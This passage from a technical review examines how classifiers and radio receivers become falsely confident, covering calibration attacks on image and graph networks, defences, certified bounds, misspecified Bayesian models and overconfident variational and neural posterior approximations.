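The large ECE values come mostly from underconfidence. An overconfidence attack that cannot change labels can raise the ECE only to about the error rate, which is 0.12 here. The ECE of 0.606 is therefore a poor measure of false confidence, because most of it comes from correctly classified images on which the attack lowered the model's confidence.

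Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images near 90% confidence, lowering it by at least ten points took about 9 queries on average, while raising it to 99% took about 37. Part of the difference comes from the probability scale. In a two-class problem, going from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4.

Calibration attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense scored 100 at separating ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. It scored 52.3 on the overconfidence version of the attack.

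These results are on images, but arithmetic shows that a receiver's decoder could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Suppose that, in the same three checks, the two wrong neighbours start at −1 and all the correct bits are at +3. The decoder moves our bit to about +3.5. If an attacker reduces the correct LLRs to +1 and enlarges the wrong ones to −7.2, the receiver's decisions do not change, but the bit ends the round at about −0.6 and flips. Counting errors at the receiver's output would miss this attack.

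### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives a selection for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
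| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but did not protect against attacks. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine points. Training on the calibration attacks did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, did best in this comparison, but it would be a bad idea in a receiver. It assumes that a good classifier is usually confident, so low confidence probably means an attack, and it moves low scores up into a narrow high range. In a radio link, uncertain bits are normal, and decoding depends on identifying them. Compression scaling would assign these bits high confidence even though they are still uncertain.

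*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by transactions. The attacker has access to the model's gradients and can add or remove a few links at the target node. The method favours changes that alter confidence without changing the predicted label, and it tracks several candidate graphs as it searches. In a test of 100 underconfidence attacks, it succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. Adding or removing links at random lowered confidence by 0.24, about two thirds as much.

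The overconfidence attack had a smaller effect. Across four datasets and five calibration methods, it raised ECE by at most about 0.03, and in several cases ECE fell. A label-preserving attack has little room to create overconfidence on average when the classifier is mostly right.

One calibration method, DCGC, stayed much better calibrated than the others under the underconfidence attack. On PubMed, a dataset of scientific papers, its ECE was 0.065 under the full attack, against 0.135 for temperature scaling. DCGC changes the weights of the links in the graph, which changes what the network computes from its input, while temperature scaling changes only the output. Dang and colleagues recommend methods like DCGC, although an attack designed around the reweighting would be a harder test. A receiver has no obvious equivalent of the graph's links.

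### How far an attacker can move stated uncertainty

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, measured the range of uncertainty that an attacker can produce. For each image they searched for the perturbations that give the lowest and highest entropy, which is zero for a fully certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The difference between these two entropies is the uncertainty span. A narrow span limits any attack on confidence, whether the attacker wants to raise it or lower it.

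They applied this to 23 classifiers that had all gone through adversarial training, and give an argument for why such training should help. Suppose the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the network's output by β. In a two-class problem, the output that minimizes the loss under attack is

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network learns to output 0.82. Adversarial training thus makes the network underconfident on clean inputs, and an attacker must shift its output further to produce false confidence.

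The measurements mostly fit this. Ledda and colleagues used a signed calibration error, which is negative for overconfidence. On clean images, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident. After the overconfidence attack, 9 were overconfident, including four of the eight trained on the ImageNet photographs. The worst of these went from −0.01 to −0.28. One model that hardly responded to attacks has an architecture known to obscure gradients, and they mark its result as unreliable. Saini and colleagues had the same difficulty when they attacked through the LDPC decoder.

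One of the most resistant models was underconfident by 39 points on clean images and still by 29 points after the attack. These figures are signed averages, in which doubt on correctly classified images can offset false confidence on misclassified ones, so a positive value does not rule out confident errors. Fitting a temperature to such a model on clean data would give a T below 1, which would enlarge all the log-odds and remove some of the protection.

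Ledda and colleagues also compared two networks that label every pixel of an image. The average span was 2.64 out of a possible 3.04 for a standard network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The networks also had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference.

### Certified bounds

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a better one. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, looked for bounds on calibration that hold for every perturbation up to a given size. They first showed that accuracy guarantees are not enough. On ImageNet, an attack that left every predicted label unchanged raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. With an adversarially trained network, the strongest attack of the same size raised it from 9.03% to 13.54%.

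Their bounds start from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's outputs. For each input, this gives a radius within which the decision cannot change, and lower and upper limits on the confidence within it. These guarantees hold only with high probability because they rely on random samples.

The limits on confidence under attack also give a worst case for the Brier score, defined here as the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when the attacker pushes the confidence of each correct decision to its lower limit and the confidence of each wrong decision to its upper limit. For example, a correct decision with limits of 0.7 and 0.95 has a squared difference of at most (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a wrong decision with limits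 of 0.6 and 0.9 has one of at most 0.9² = 0.81.

The ECE is harder to bound, because changing a confidence can also move it to another bin. Emde and colleagues treat the choice of bins and confidences as one optimization problem and solve it approximately. If the solver misses the largest possible ECE, the true worst case is higher than the reported one, so the ECE figure, unlike the Brier bound, is only an estimate of a certificate.

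The estimates are also high. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, the best adversarially trained models had a worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) of 56% at the largest radius in the comparison. Training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration lowered this to 47%. At that radius, only 35 to 38% of predictions were certifiably correct. On ImageNet, the same training changed the results by 1 to 2%.

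Applying this to a neural receiver would raise two problems. The first is computing time. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and Elnashar measured 24 milliseconds per slot for DeepRx on an older graphics card. At that speed, running 100,000 copies one after another would take 40 minutes for a single millisecond of signal. The second is that the bounds cover only decisions that the perturbation cannot change, while the attacks on neural receivers in the previous section could change the sign of an LLR. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidates instead of one probability, offers a different kind of guarantee.

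## Why a correct calculation can be confidently wrong when the noise model is wrong

Most of the overconfident receivers described so far were trained networks, but a receiver that applies Bayes' rule exactly can fail in the same way if its noise model leaves out the attacker. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the assumed model of the data doesn't match the process that produced them.

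### One bit, many samples

Suppose a transmitter sends one bit N times, each time as +0.2 or −0.2, through Gaussian noise of variance 1. The receiver has the correct amplitude and noise variance, and the two bit values are equally likely beforehand. Each sample y adds 2 · 0.2 · y = 0.4y to the LLR, so

LLR = 0.4 · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N).

If the bit is +1 and nobody interferes, the samples average 0.2 and the expected LLR is 0.08N, which is +8 at N = 100 and +80 at N = 1,000.

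Now an attacker adds −0.3 to every sample. The average drops to −0.1 and the expected LLR becomes −0.04N, so on average the receiver becomes more certain of the wrong bit as it collects more samples. At N = 100 the expected LLR is −4, which gives the wrong bit a probability of 98%. At N = 1,000 it is −40, which gives the correct bit a probability of about four in a billion billion. Noise makes the LLR vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.4√N. As a result, the receiver still chooses the correct bit about one time in six at N = 100, but less than one time in a thousand at N = 1,000.

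The perturbation is strong relative to the signal, with a PSR of +3.5 dB, far above the −10 dB at which Saini and colleagues made half the NeuralReceiver's blocks fail. But it is weak relative to the noise, with only 9% of the noise's power. Independent random noise of the same power as the perturbation would leave the expected LLR at +80 and barely widen its spread, whereas the perturbation does damage because it points the same way in every sample.

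### The closest hypothesis wins

The rate of −0.04 per sample has a general explanation. Let p be the true distribution of a sample, and let f₊ and f₋ be the distributions that the receiver assumes for the two bit values. The expected contribution of one sample to the LLR is

average of ln(f₊/f₋) = D(p‖f₋) − D(p‖f₊),

where D is the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with variance 1, D is half the squared difference between their means. The attacked samples have mean −0.1, so the divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 from the −1 hypothesis and 0.3²/2 = 0.045 from the +1 hypothesis. The difference is −0.04. Neither hypothesis is true, and the LLR records only which one is less far from the truth.

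Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the general case, in which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the true distribution in KL divergence as data accumulate. In the simplest version, the samples are independent draws from one distribution, a single hypothesis is closest, and the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it (the KL condition). For a short list of hypotheses, such as two bit values, this result is little more than the law of large numbers. For infinite families, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior satisfies the KL condition but the posterior fails to settle near the closest density. They also prove concentration under extra conditions on the shape or size of the family, building on work by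 Kleijn and van der Vaart in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006).

An attacker can vary the perturbation from sample to sample. The repeated bit's LLR depends only on the sum of the samples, so any perturbation that averages −0.3 has the same effect as a constant −0.3. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) finds similar behavior when the data's distribution shifts with a learner's own actions. Beliefs then concentrate near the models that are closest to the true distribution on average over the actions so far.

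When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate this with a model that allows a coin's probability of heads to be only 0.2 or 0.8. If the coin is fair, both values are equally wrong. Yet 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, in favour of 0.8.

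An attacker can cancel the transmitted +0.2 exactly by adding −0.2 to every sample. The samples then contain no information about the bit, so the correct probability for each bit value is 50%. But at N = 1,000, the LLR has a standard deviation of 12.6 around zero, so the receiver is more than 99% confident in the wrong bit about 36% of the time.

Misspecification can also make a posterior too wide or too narrow even when its centre is right. *Variational bagging* (2025) compares the variance of a misspecified posterior with the variance of the estimate across repeated datasets, and the two generally differ. If a receiver estimating a constant assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, its nominal 95% intervals contain the constant only about 67% of the time, however many samples it collects.

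### Allowing for an unknown offset

One repair is to put the attacker into the model. Let every sample contain a common offset c, unknown to the receiver, with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance 0.09. The sample average ȳ then has variance 0.09 + 1/N around ±0.2, and the LLR becomes

LLR = 0.4ȳ / (0.09 + 1/N).

At N = 1,000, the attacked average of −0.1 gives an LLR of −0.44, so the wrong bit has a probability of about 61% instead of near certainty. The decision is still wrong, but the LLR is small enough that a decoder can correct the error. However, the LLR for a clean signal also falls, from +80 to +0.88, which gives the right bit a probability of only about 71%. More samples hardly help, because they reduce 1/N and leave the 0.09 unchanged.

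For this signal, no better calculation can make a receiver confident on clean input without also making it confidently wrong under some attacks. A clean +1 produces samples with mean 0.2, and so does a transmitted −1 to which an attacker has added +0.4. The two cases have the same distribution, so a receiver that gives +1 a probability of 99.9% in the first case must also do so in the second, where it is wrong. The designer can only choose how likely the receiver considers such an attack before the signal arrives.

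The transmitter can avoid this error by flipping the sign of half the samples in a pattern shared with the receiver in advance. The receiver flips them back before adding them up, which cancels any constant offset, so the expected LLR is +80 with or without the −0.3. If the attacker learns the pattern and flips the perturbation to match, the LLR falls to −40 again. If the pattern stays secret and the attacker guesses at random, the perturbation typically shifts the LLR by only about 4.

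Pilots offer a similar defense with a similar weakness. With 500 of the 1,000 samples as pilots, the receiver can estimate the offset and subtract it. The expected LLR is then about +20 whether the signal is clean or the attacker shifts every sample by −0.3. But if the attacker shifts only the data, the receiver estimates an offset of about zero and reports an LLR of about −10, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99% for the wrong bit.

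The size of the offset also matters. A shift of −1 is more than three standard deviations out under the assumed prior, and it brings the probability of the wrong bit back to 97%. A prior with heavier tails helps here. The table compares the Gaussian prior with a Cauchy prior of scale 0.3, which gives large offsets much more probability. In the table, the transmitted bit is +1, N is 1,000, and the sample average equals its expected value.

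| Offset added | No offset in the model | Gaussian offset | Cauchy offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right bit, ~100% | Right bit, 71% | Right bit, 73% |
| −0.3 | Wrong bit, ~100% | Wrong bit, 61% | Wrong bit, 64% |
| −1 | Wrong bit, ~100% | Wrong bit, 97% | Wrong bit, 71% |

With the Cauchy prior, no received signal can raise the probability of either bit above 78%. This guarantee holds even in the worst case, but it also caps confidence in correct answers at 78%.

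### Estimating the jamming for each candidate

Researchers have built several methods that model the corruption. Their tests mostly used random or accidental corruption, and none optimized a perturbation against the method being tested.

*Anti-Jamming Modulation for OFDM Systems under Jamming Attacks* (Yun, Park and Jeon, 2025) presents the method closest to the receiver problem. The transmitter spreads each group of symbols over several subcarriers, the separate frequencies of an OFDM signal. In one of the main configurations, four bits become two QPSK symbols, which a fixed matrix mixes across four subcarriers. A jammer may hit any of the four, and the receiver has no advance information about which ones or how strongly.

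For each of the 16 possible symbol pairs, the receiver subtracts what that pair would have produced and keeps the remainder, e. It then tries every possible number J of jammed subcarriers, assigning the jamming to the J largest remainders. Its estimate of the jamming variance is

(‖e‖² − Nσ²) / J, or zero if that is negative,

where N is now the number of subcarriers in the group and σ² is the ordinary noise variance. The likelihood gives less weight to the subcarriers marked as jammed, but it also falls as the estimated jamming grows. A wrong candidate usually leaves larger remainders, needs more jamming to explain them, and loses.

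In simulations with a quarter of the subcarriers jammed at 100 times the signal's power, the scheme's bit error rate was about 0.005. Four existing OFDM schemes stayed above 0.1, even at half the data rate. Estimating the jamming variance worked almost as well as knowing the true value. The scheme avoids the trade-off in the repeated-bit example because the clean subcarriers in each group still identify the symbols. Each group must therefore have at least as many clean subcarriers as symbols.

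Most of these tests used random Gaussian jamming. In the hardest test, a reactive jammer observed the transmission perfectly and hit the strongest half of the subcarriers, and the bit error rate stayed below 0.01. The jammer chose which subcarriers to hit, but the signal it sent was still random. An attacker who knew the mixing matrix and the channel could do more by adding the difference between the true candidate and a false one on three of the four subcarriers. The received signal would then fit the true candidate only if three subcarriers were jammed, but it would fit the false one if just one was. Yun and colleagues argue that a real jammer would struggle to get this information. They report bit errors and throughput, so we don't know whether the method's confidence remains reliable.

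### Training on contaminated data

Many scientific models have no usable formula for the likelihood, so we can't edit the formula to account for corruption. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) avoids the need for one by training a network on simulated pairs of parameters and observations, much as DeepRx learns from simulated bits and signals. We can then include corruption in the simulator.

In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) first trained a network to estimate the mean of Gaussian samples, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. One contaminant of value v shifts the exact posterior mean of n samples by about v/(n + 2), without limit as v grows. The network's estimates shifted by the same amount. The network was therefore sensitive to outliers because it correctly reproduced exact Bayesian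 inference under the wrong model, and making it more accurate would not have reduced that sensitivity.

The next test was on the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how fast people make simple choices. In this model, evidence accumulates at a drift rate until it reaches one of two boundaries, and a separate parameter covers the time spent on perceiving and responding. The standard network failed with a single false reaction time among 100 trials in one condition, whether that time was 0.01 or 20 seconds. With several very short times, it estimated a negative time for perceiving and responding.

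The robust networks trained on data in which each trial had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random choice with a reaction time from another distribution. The best network overall drew these reaction times from a Cauchy distribution folded onto positive values, and it remained robust until about 25% of the trials in the condition were false. A network trained with contaminants spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds tolerated more long outliers but fewer short ones than the Cauchy network. Robustness depended on how well the training contaminants covered the ones in the test.

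On clean data, the Cauchy-trained network's accuracy was 12 to 24% worse than the standard network's, depending on the parameter. The standard network's posterior variance was only 57 to 73% as large as the Cauchy-trained network's. The loss was much smaller in the Gaussian example, where accuracy almost didn't change and efficiency fell by 9%.

The breakdown points were measured by repeating one extreme value, and they could be lower if an attacker chose the values. In the Gaussian example, a contaminant's influence on the Cauchy-trained network resembled its influence on Tukey's biweight, a classical robust method that ignores extreme values. An attacker facing the biweight would use moderate outliers, because a contaminant's influence on it peaks at about 2.7 standard deviations with the cutoff that Wu and colleagues used.

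The attack on the repeated bit is even harder for such methods to handle because it has no outliers. It shifts all the samples together, each by less than a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a method that discounts unusual samples would discount almost nothing. Contaminated training could cover this case only if the simulated corruption included coherent shifts, and the network would then perform worse on clean signals, as the offset model does.

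### Learning the error from real observations

The designer of a contaminated simulator has to guess the corruption. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) introduces robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), which instead learns the corruption from real observations whose true parameters are unknown. RVNP first trains one network to imitate the simulator's likelihood and another to estimate the posterior. It then adds Gaussian error to the simulator's output and adjusts the error's covariance, together with the posterior network, until the model fits the real observations well. Finally, it freezes the error model and trains the posterior network further on simulations that include the error.

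Each task used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 "real" observations, with 1,000 more for testing. The "real" observations came from a deliberately altered simulator, so the true parameters were known for scoring. The table shows the difference between actual and stated coverage, averaged over levels. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and a posterior whose credible regions never contained the true parameters would score about −0.5. The fixed-error method adds a corruption model chosen in advance. The RVNP column reports the version whose error covariance varies with the parameters.

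| Task | What the simulator got wrong | Standard NPE | Fixed error | RVNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Missing cells in tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Weekend cases reported late | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Noise of 20%, assumed to be 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra | Stars from an unusual population | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |
| Damped pendulum | Friction left out | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.47 |

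In the epidemic experiment, moving just 5% of weekend cases to Monday made standard NPE severely overconfident. RVNP corrected this, and its learned covariance was largest for the two summary statistics it weighted least. When the simulator was correct, RVNP was somewhat underconfident (0.13, against 0.02 for standard NPE) and gave the true parameters about a third of the probability density that standard NPE did, based on average log densities.

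Every method failed on the damped pendulum, where the task is to infer the frequency and amplitude of a swing that shrinks over time because of friction. In the summaries that the network receives, a damped swing looks like an undamped one with a smaller amplitude. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that unlabelled observations therefore don't reveal that the model is wrong. The repeated bit had the same ambiguity, with an offset instead of friction. RVNP's error model also has mean zero, so it can widen the posterior but cannot represent a systematic shift.

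Deliberate attacks tend to be of this kind, because an attacker who wants a receiver to decide −1 makes the signal resemble a −1. An attacker could also strike rarely, so that attacked signals are a small part of the observations the error model learns from. Nobody tested RVNP against an adversary, and its good results are for accidental errors that widen or distort the data without imitating another parameter value.

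### Tempered posteriors

A simpler approach leaves the noise model as it is and gives it less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β:

p_β(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · p(x | θ)^β.

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting β near zero gives a posterior close to the prior. Generalized Bayesian inference replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss, such as one that limits the effect of outliers.

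For a single bit with equal prior probabilities, tempering multiplies the LLR by β, so it is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/β. With β = 0.1, the LLR of −40 in the repeated-bit example becomes −4 at N = 1,000, but it reaches −40 again by N = 10,000. Tempering slows the posterior's concentration but doesn't change which hypothesis it concentrates on, because the closest hypothesis in KL divergence is the same for every β. The offset model is equivalent to setting β = 1/(1 + 0.09N), which shrinks as N grows, so a fixed β cannot reproduce it.

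Choosing β usually requires recomputing the posterior many times. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network that takes both the data and β as input. They give two methods for training it. The first generates tempered training examples with a random search guided by a learned gradient. The second reuses ordinary simulations and weights each by an estimate of p(x | θ)^(β−1), up to a factor that depends only on x. The second takes less computation but becomes unreliable far from β = 1, where a few simulations receive most of the total weight. It also cannot recover parameter regions that the original simulations missed. Sun and colleagues say it offers limited robustness to severe misspecification.

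On four benchmarks, they compared the network's samples with reference samples from the same tempered posterior. The results were broadly competitive but got worse on harder problems and at extreme values of β. These tests measure how well the network approximates the tempered posterior, not whether that posterior contains the truth when the data are corrupted. None of the tests involves an attack.

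Sun and colleagues also applied the second version to real recordings from neurons, using a simulator with eight parameters and known defects. They describe the posteriors for individual parameters as stable, with only modest changes between β = 0.1 and β = 2. But if the data dominate the prior, a posterior's width scales with 1/√β, so it should be roughly 4.5 times as wide at β = 0.1 as at β = 2. The small change suggests either that the recordings contain little information about those parameters or that the network responds too weakly to β. The experiment cannot show which, because the true parameter values for the recorded neurons are unknown.

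## How variational and neural approximations add false confidence

Even with the right noise model, a receiver can be overconfident because it outputs an approximation to the posterior. An algorithm may fit a simple distribution to each signal, or a trained network may produce one directly. These two methods can fail for different reasons, so a fix for one may not help the other.

### The direction of the divergence

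Suppose the received signal shows that two bits are very likely equal but doesn't favor either value. The true posterior P gives probability 0.49 to (++), 0.49 to (−−), and 0.01 each to (+−) and (−+). Each bit on its own is equally likely to be + or −, so its correct LLR is zero.

Variational methods often look for an approximation Q in which the bits are independent, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. No such Q can express "equal, but unknown", so the answer depends on how the method measures the error. Most minimize D(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over Q. A Q that is certain of (++) has

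D(Q‖P) = ln(1/0.49) ≈ 0.71.

A Q that is undecided about both bits gives each pair a probability of 0.25, so

D(Q‖P) = ½ ln(0.25/0.49) + ½ ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ 1.27.

The undecided Q does worse because it puts half its probability on pairs that are almost impossible. The certain Q incurs no extra penalty for giving (−−) zero probability, because the average runs only over outcomes to which Q gives nonzero probability. The best independent Q gives each bit a 97.6% probability of being +, so it gives (++) a probability of about 95%, although the true probability is 49%. An equally good solution favours (−−) instead.

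| Independent-bit approximation | Probability that each bit is + | D(Q‖P) | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of (++) | 100% | 0.71 | Infinite |
| Best under D(Q‖P) | 97.6% | 0.67 | 2.96 |
| Undecided | 50% | 1.27 | 0.60 |

D(P‖Q) averages over the true posterior instead, so it heavily penalizes a Q that gives (−−) almost no probability. Among approximations that treat the bits as independent, the one that minimizes D(P‖Q) always matches each bit's true probability, here 50%. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe D(Q‖P) as mode-seeking and D(P‖Q) as mass-covering in *Joint Sparse Graph for Enhanced MIMO-AFDM Receiver Design*. The mass-covering Q is also inaccurate, because it gives (+−) a probability of 25% when the true probability is 1%. A decoder that receives this Q therefore lacks the information that the bits are almost certainly equal.

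In this symmetric example, mode-seeking occurs only when the bits agree with a probability above about 88%. Below that, the Q that minimizes D(Q‖P) gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each bit.

### A slight tilt can reverse the answer

If the evidence shifts slightly, so that (++) has probability 0.50 and (−−) has 0.48, the correct LLR for each bit is +0.04, but the best mean-field approximation gives +3.7. Swapping the two probabilities changes the correct LLR to −0.04 and the approximation to −3.7. An attacker could therefore make such a receiver switch from a confident + to a confident − by moving the true posterior by only two percentage points.

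In practice the starting point matters as well, because the algorithms improve Q one variable at a time and may stop at a local optimum. In the original example, if b is the current probability that the second bit is +, the update for the first bit is

LLR = (2b − 1) · ln 49.

Starting from b = 0.6 and alternating between the bits, the updates give 0.78, 1.44, 2.40 and 3.25, and settle at 3.7. An initial lean of ten points has become near-certainty without any new evidence. The lean can persist even when the evidence is against it. If (++) has probability 0.20 and (−−) has probability 0.78, an algorithm that starts close to (++) still settles near it, and gives each bit a 91% probability of being + when the correct figure is 21%.

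These figures come from a toy posterior. Real detectors have many more variables and usually some direct evidence about each one, but current designs use the same objective. Zheng and Kang (2025), in *A Variational Bayesian Detector for Affine Frequency Division Multiplexing*, minimize D(Q‖P) with independent symbols, starting from the output of a linear equalizer. Affine frequency division multiplexing (AFDM) is an alternative to OFDM for fast-moving users. An attack on such a detector could target the starting point as well as the evidence.

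None of this explains the failures of DeepRx or the NeuralReceiver. Cross-entropy training and NPE both minimize D(P‖Q). In the two-bit example, a network with enough capacity and training data would output an LLR of zero for each bit.

### When committing to one answer is useful

A version of the two-bit problem occurs in practice in blind equalizers, which work without pilots. Buvarp and Werner (2026), in *Variational Blind Equalization for Dual-Polarization Free-Space Quantum Communications*, study two QPSK streams that share an optical link on two polarizations of light. They prove that, even without noise, the received signal leaves 32 possibilities for the transmitted symbols, because the streams may be swapped and each may be rotated by any multiple of 90°. A receiver with no other information should give each possibility a probability of about 3% and every bit an LLR of zero.

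Spreading probability evenly over all 32 versions would be correct but useless. Mode-seeking is an advantage here, because the receiver can later use a few known symbols to identify the right version. An approximation that covers only one version has a D(Q‖P) of only ln 32, or about 3.5 nats, however long the block is. Lauinger and colleagues minimize this divergence in their blind equalizer, with a Q that treats even the real and imaginary parts of each symbol as independent. The equalizer's reported confidence is best read as conditional on having picked the right version, and it becomes false confidence if a later stage uses it without that condition.

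Buvarp and Werner also compared divergence directions, but their results bear on false confidence only indirectly. Their network estimates the channel through eight hidden variables, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of those variables close to a fixed Gaussian prior. They varied the direction of the divergence in that penalty, so neither version measures the distance to the true posterior. (They call D(Q‖prior) "forward", a name that much of the literature gives to the opposite direction.)

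The direction of the divergence still affects how narrow Q can become. If the prior for one hidden variable has a standard deviation of 1 and Q has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, D(Q‖prior) is 1.8 and D(prior‖Q) is 47. With the same weight in training, D(prior‖Q) therefore penalizes a narrow Q much more heavily than D(Q‖prior) does.

With 32 known symbol pairs per block and a weight fixed in advance for each penalty, the median channel error was 0.0320 without any penalty, 0.0321 with D(Q‖prior), and 0.0304 with D(prior‖Q) or any of three mixtures of the two directions. In a preliminary test, ordinary least squares had an error of 0.0177, well below the networks. None of the penalties meaningfully improved the fully blind receiver. Buvarp and Werner measured the accuracy of the channel estimate and the equalized signal, and explicitly do not treat the variances of the hidden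 variables as calibrated uncertainty about the channel. The direction that gives the most accurate estimates may therefore not give the best-calibrated confidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the two-bit example, neither bit has any evidence of its own. The first bit's LLR of 3.7 comes from the second, which got it from the first. Belief propagation avoids this circularity by excluding from each message to a node whatever that node contributed. With only two bits, the messages then carry no information, and both LLRs stay at the correct value of zero.

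The rule is exact only if the graph has no loops. For example, three bits might each have an LLR of 0.4 from their own sample, with a constraint on each pair that multiplies the odds of agreement by nine. Even if the bits were certain to be equal, the three samples together would justify an LLR of only 1.2. Summing over all eight combinations gives the correct LLR for each bit, which is 1.16, or a probability of 76%.

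Belief propagation gives bit 1 an LLR of 1.04 after the first round, which is slightly too low. In the second round, the message from bit 2 to bit 1 already includes bit 3's sample, and the message from bit 3 includes bit 2's sample. Bit 1's LLR therefore includes both samples twice and rises to 1.53. From the third round on, bit 1's own sample also comes back to it. The LLR settles at 2.7, a probability of 94%, which is more than all the evidence could support. If noise or an attacker had reversed the three samples, belief propagation would assign the same probability to the wrong value of each bit.

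If every piece of evidence were repeated equally often, the LLRs would all be too large by the same factor, and temperature scaling could correct them. Unequal repetition can change the decision. Suppose a bit's own sample contributes −1 to its LLR, favoring the wrong value, and other bits contribute +1.5. The total is +0.5, which favors the right value. If a loop counts the sample three times and the rest once, the total is −1.5, and the receiver is 82% confident in the wrong value. LDPC codes limit the problem by avoiding short loops, but the detector in front of the decoder may have many, since each received value can depend on several symbols.

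Luo and colleagues join the detector and the LDPC decoder into one graph and remove repeated evidence at each exchange. One version of their receiver uses belief propagation. The other uses expectation propagation, which replaces each message with a Gaussian chosen to minimize D(P‖Q) locally. Before a symbol sends its belief to a received value, it subtracts what that value told it in the previous round:

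1/v_out = 1/v_total − 1/v_in,

where v_total is the variance of the symbol's full belief, v_in that of the incoming message and v_out that of the reply. The detector likewise passes the decoder only what it learned from the received signal, and the decoder returns only what it learned from the parity checks. This removes the immediate echo but not evidence that returns by a longer route.

Zheng and Kang tested their mean-field detector against a message-passing detector, using QPSK and 256 symbols per frame. The mean-field detector had the lower bit error rate on channels with three and five paths, and usually converged within three rounds. With five paths, the message-passing detector oscillated. Zheng and Kang attribute its weaker results to loops in the graph.

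Their algorithm also departs from pure mean-field inference in a way that should reduce its confidence. To update one symbol, it subtracts the expected contribution of all the others, then treats what remains as that symbol plus noise of variance

N₀ + Σ (energy of symbol m's channel) · (variance of symbol m),

where N₀ is the receiver's noise and the sum runs over the other symbols. In the strict update for D(Q‖P), the sum drops out, because the uncertainty about the other symbols adds the same constant to every candidate. The strict version therefore treats its current guesses about the interference as exact. If N₀ is 0.1 and a single undecided interferer contributes 0.5, the strict update makes the LLR six times as large as Zheng and Kang's. They report error rates and convergence speed, neither of which shows whether the confidence is right. Fast convergence is compatible with strong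 false confidence, as the two-bit example illustrates.

### Overconfidence on clean simulated data

Networks trained on D(P‖Q) can also be overconfident because they see a finite number of examples. Suppose that for a certain kind of signal the transmitted bit is 1 with probability 99%. About 37% of training sets with 100 such signals contain none whose bit is 0. In that case, the loss on those examples keeps falling as the LLR grows past its correct value of 4.6. A larger training set or stopping the training early makes this overconfidence less likely.

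*A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2022) measures how common overconfidence is in scientific inference, mainly by testing expected coverage. The experimenter draws parameters from the prior, simulates an observation, and checks whether, for example, the network's 95% region contains the true parameters. If it does so in fewer than 95% of cases, the method is overconfident at that level. The test data come from the same simulator as the training data, so neither misspecification nor an attacker can be the cause. Delaunoy's *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024) includes this study along with several proposed remedies.

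The study covered seven problems, including a queue, an epidemic, a predator-prey system and the masses of two colliding black holes. The training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method, including NPE and older methods that use no neural network, was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets generally made the overconfidence worse, and large ones did not guarantee reliable coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though sometimes not enough to remove the overconfidence.

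Amortized methods tended to do better than sequential ones, which run new simulations near their current estimate. Delaunoy suggests that if an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameter values, a sequential method runs few simulations from them in the next round and has little chance to recover. Amortized methods also take much less computation to check, because one trained network can process thousands of test cases. For sequential methods, the study had to repeat the whole procedure on 300 observations for each training budget.

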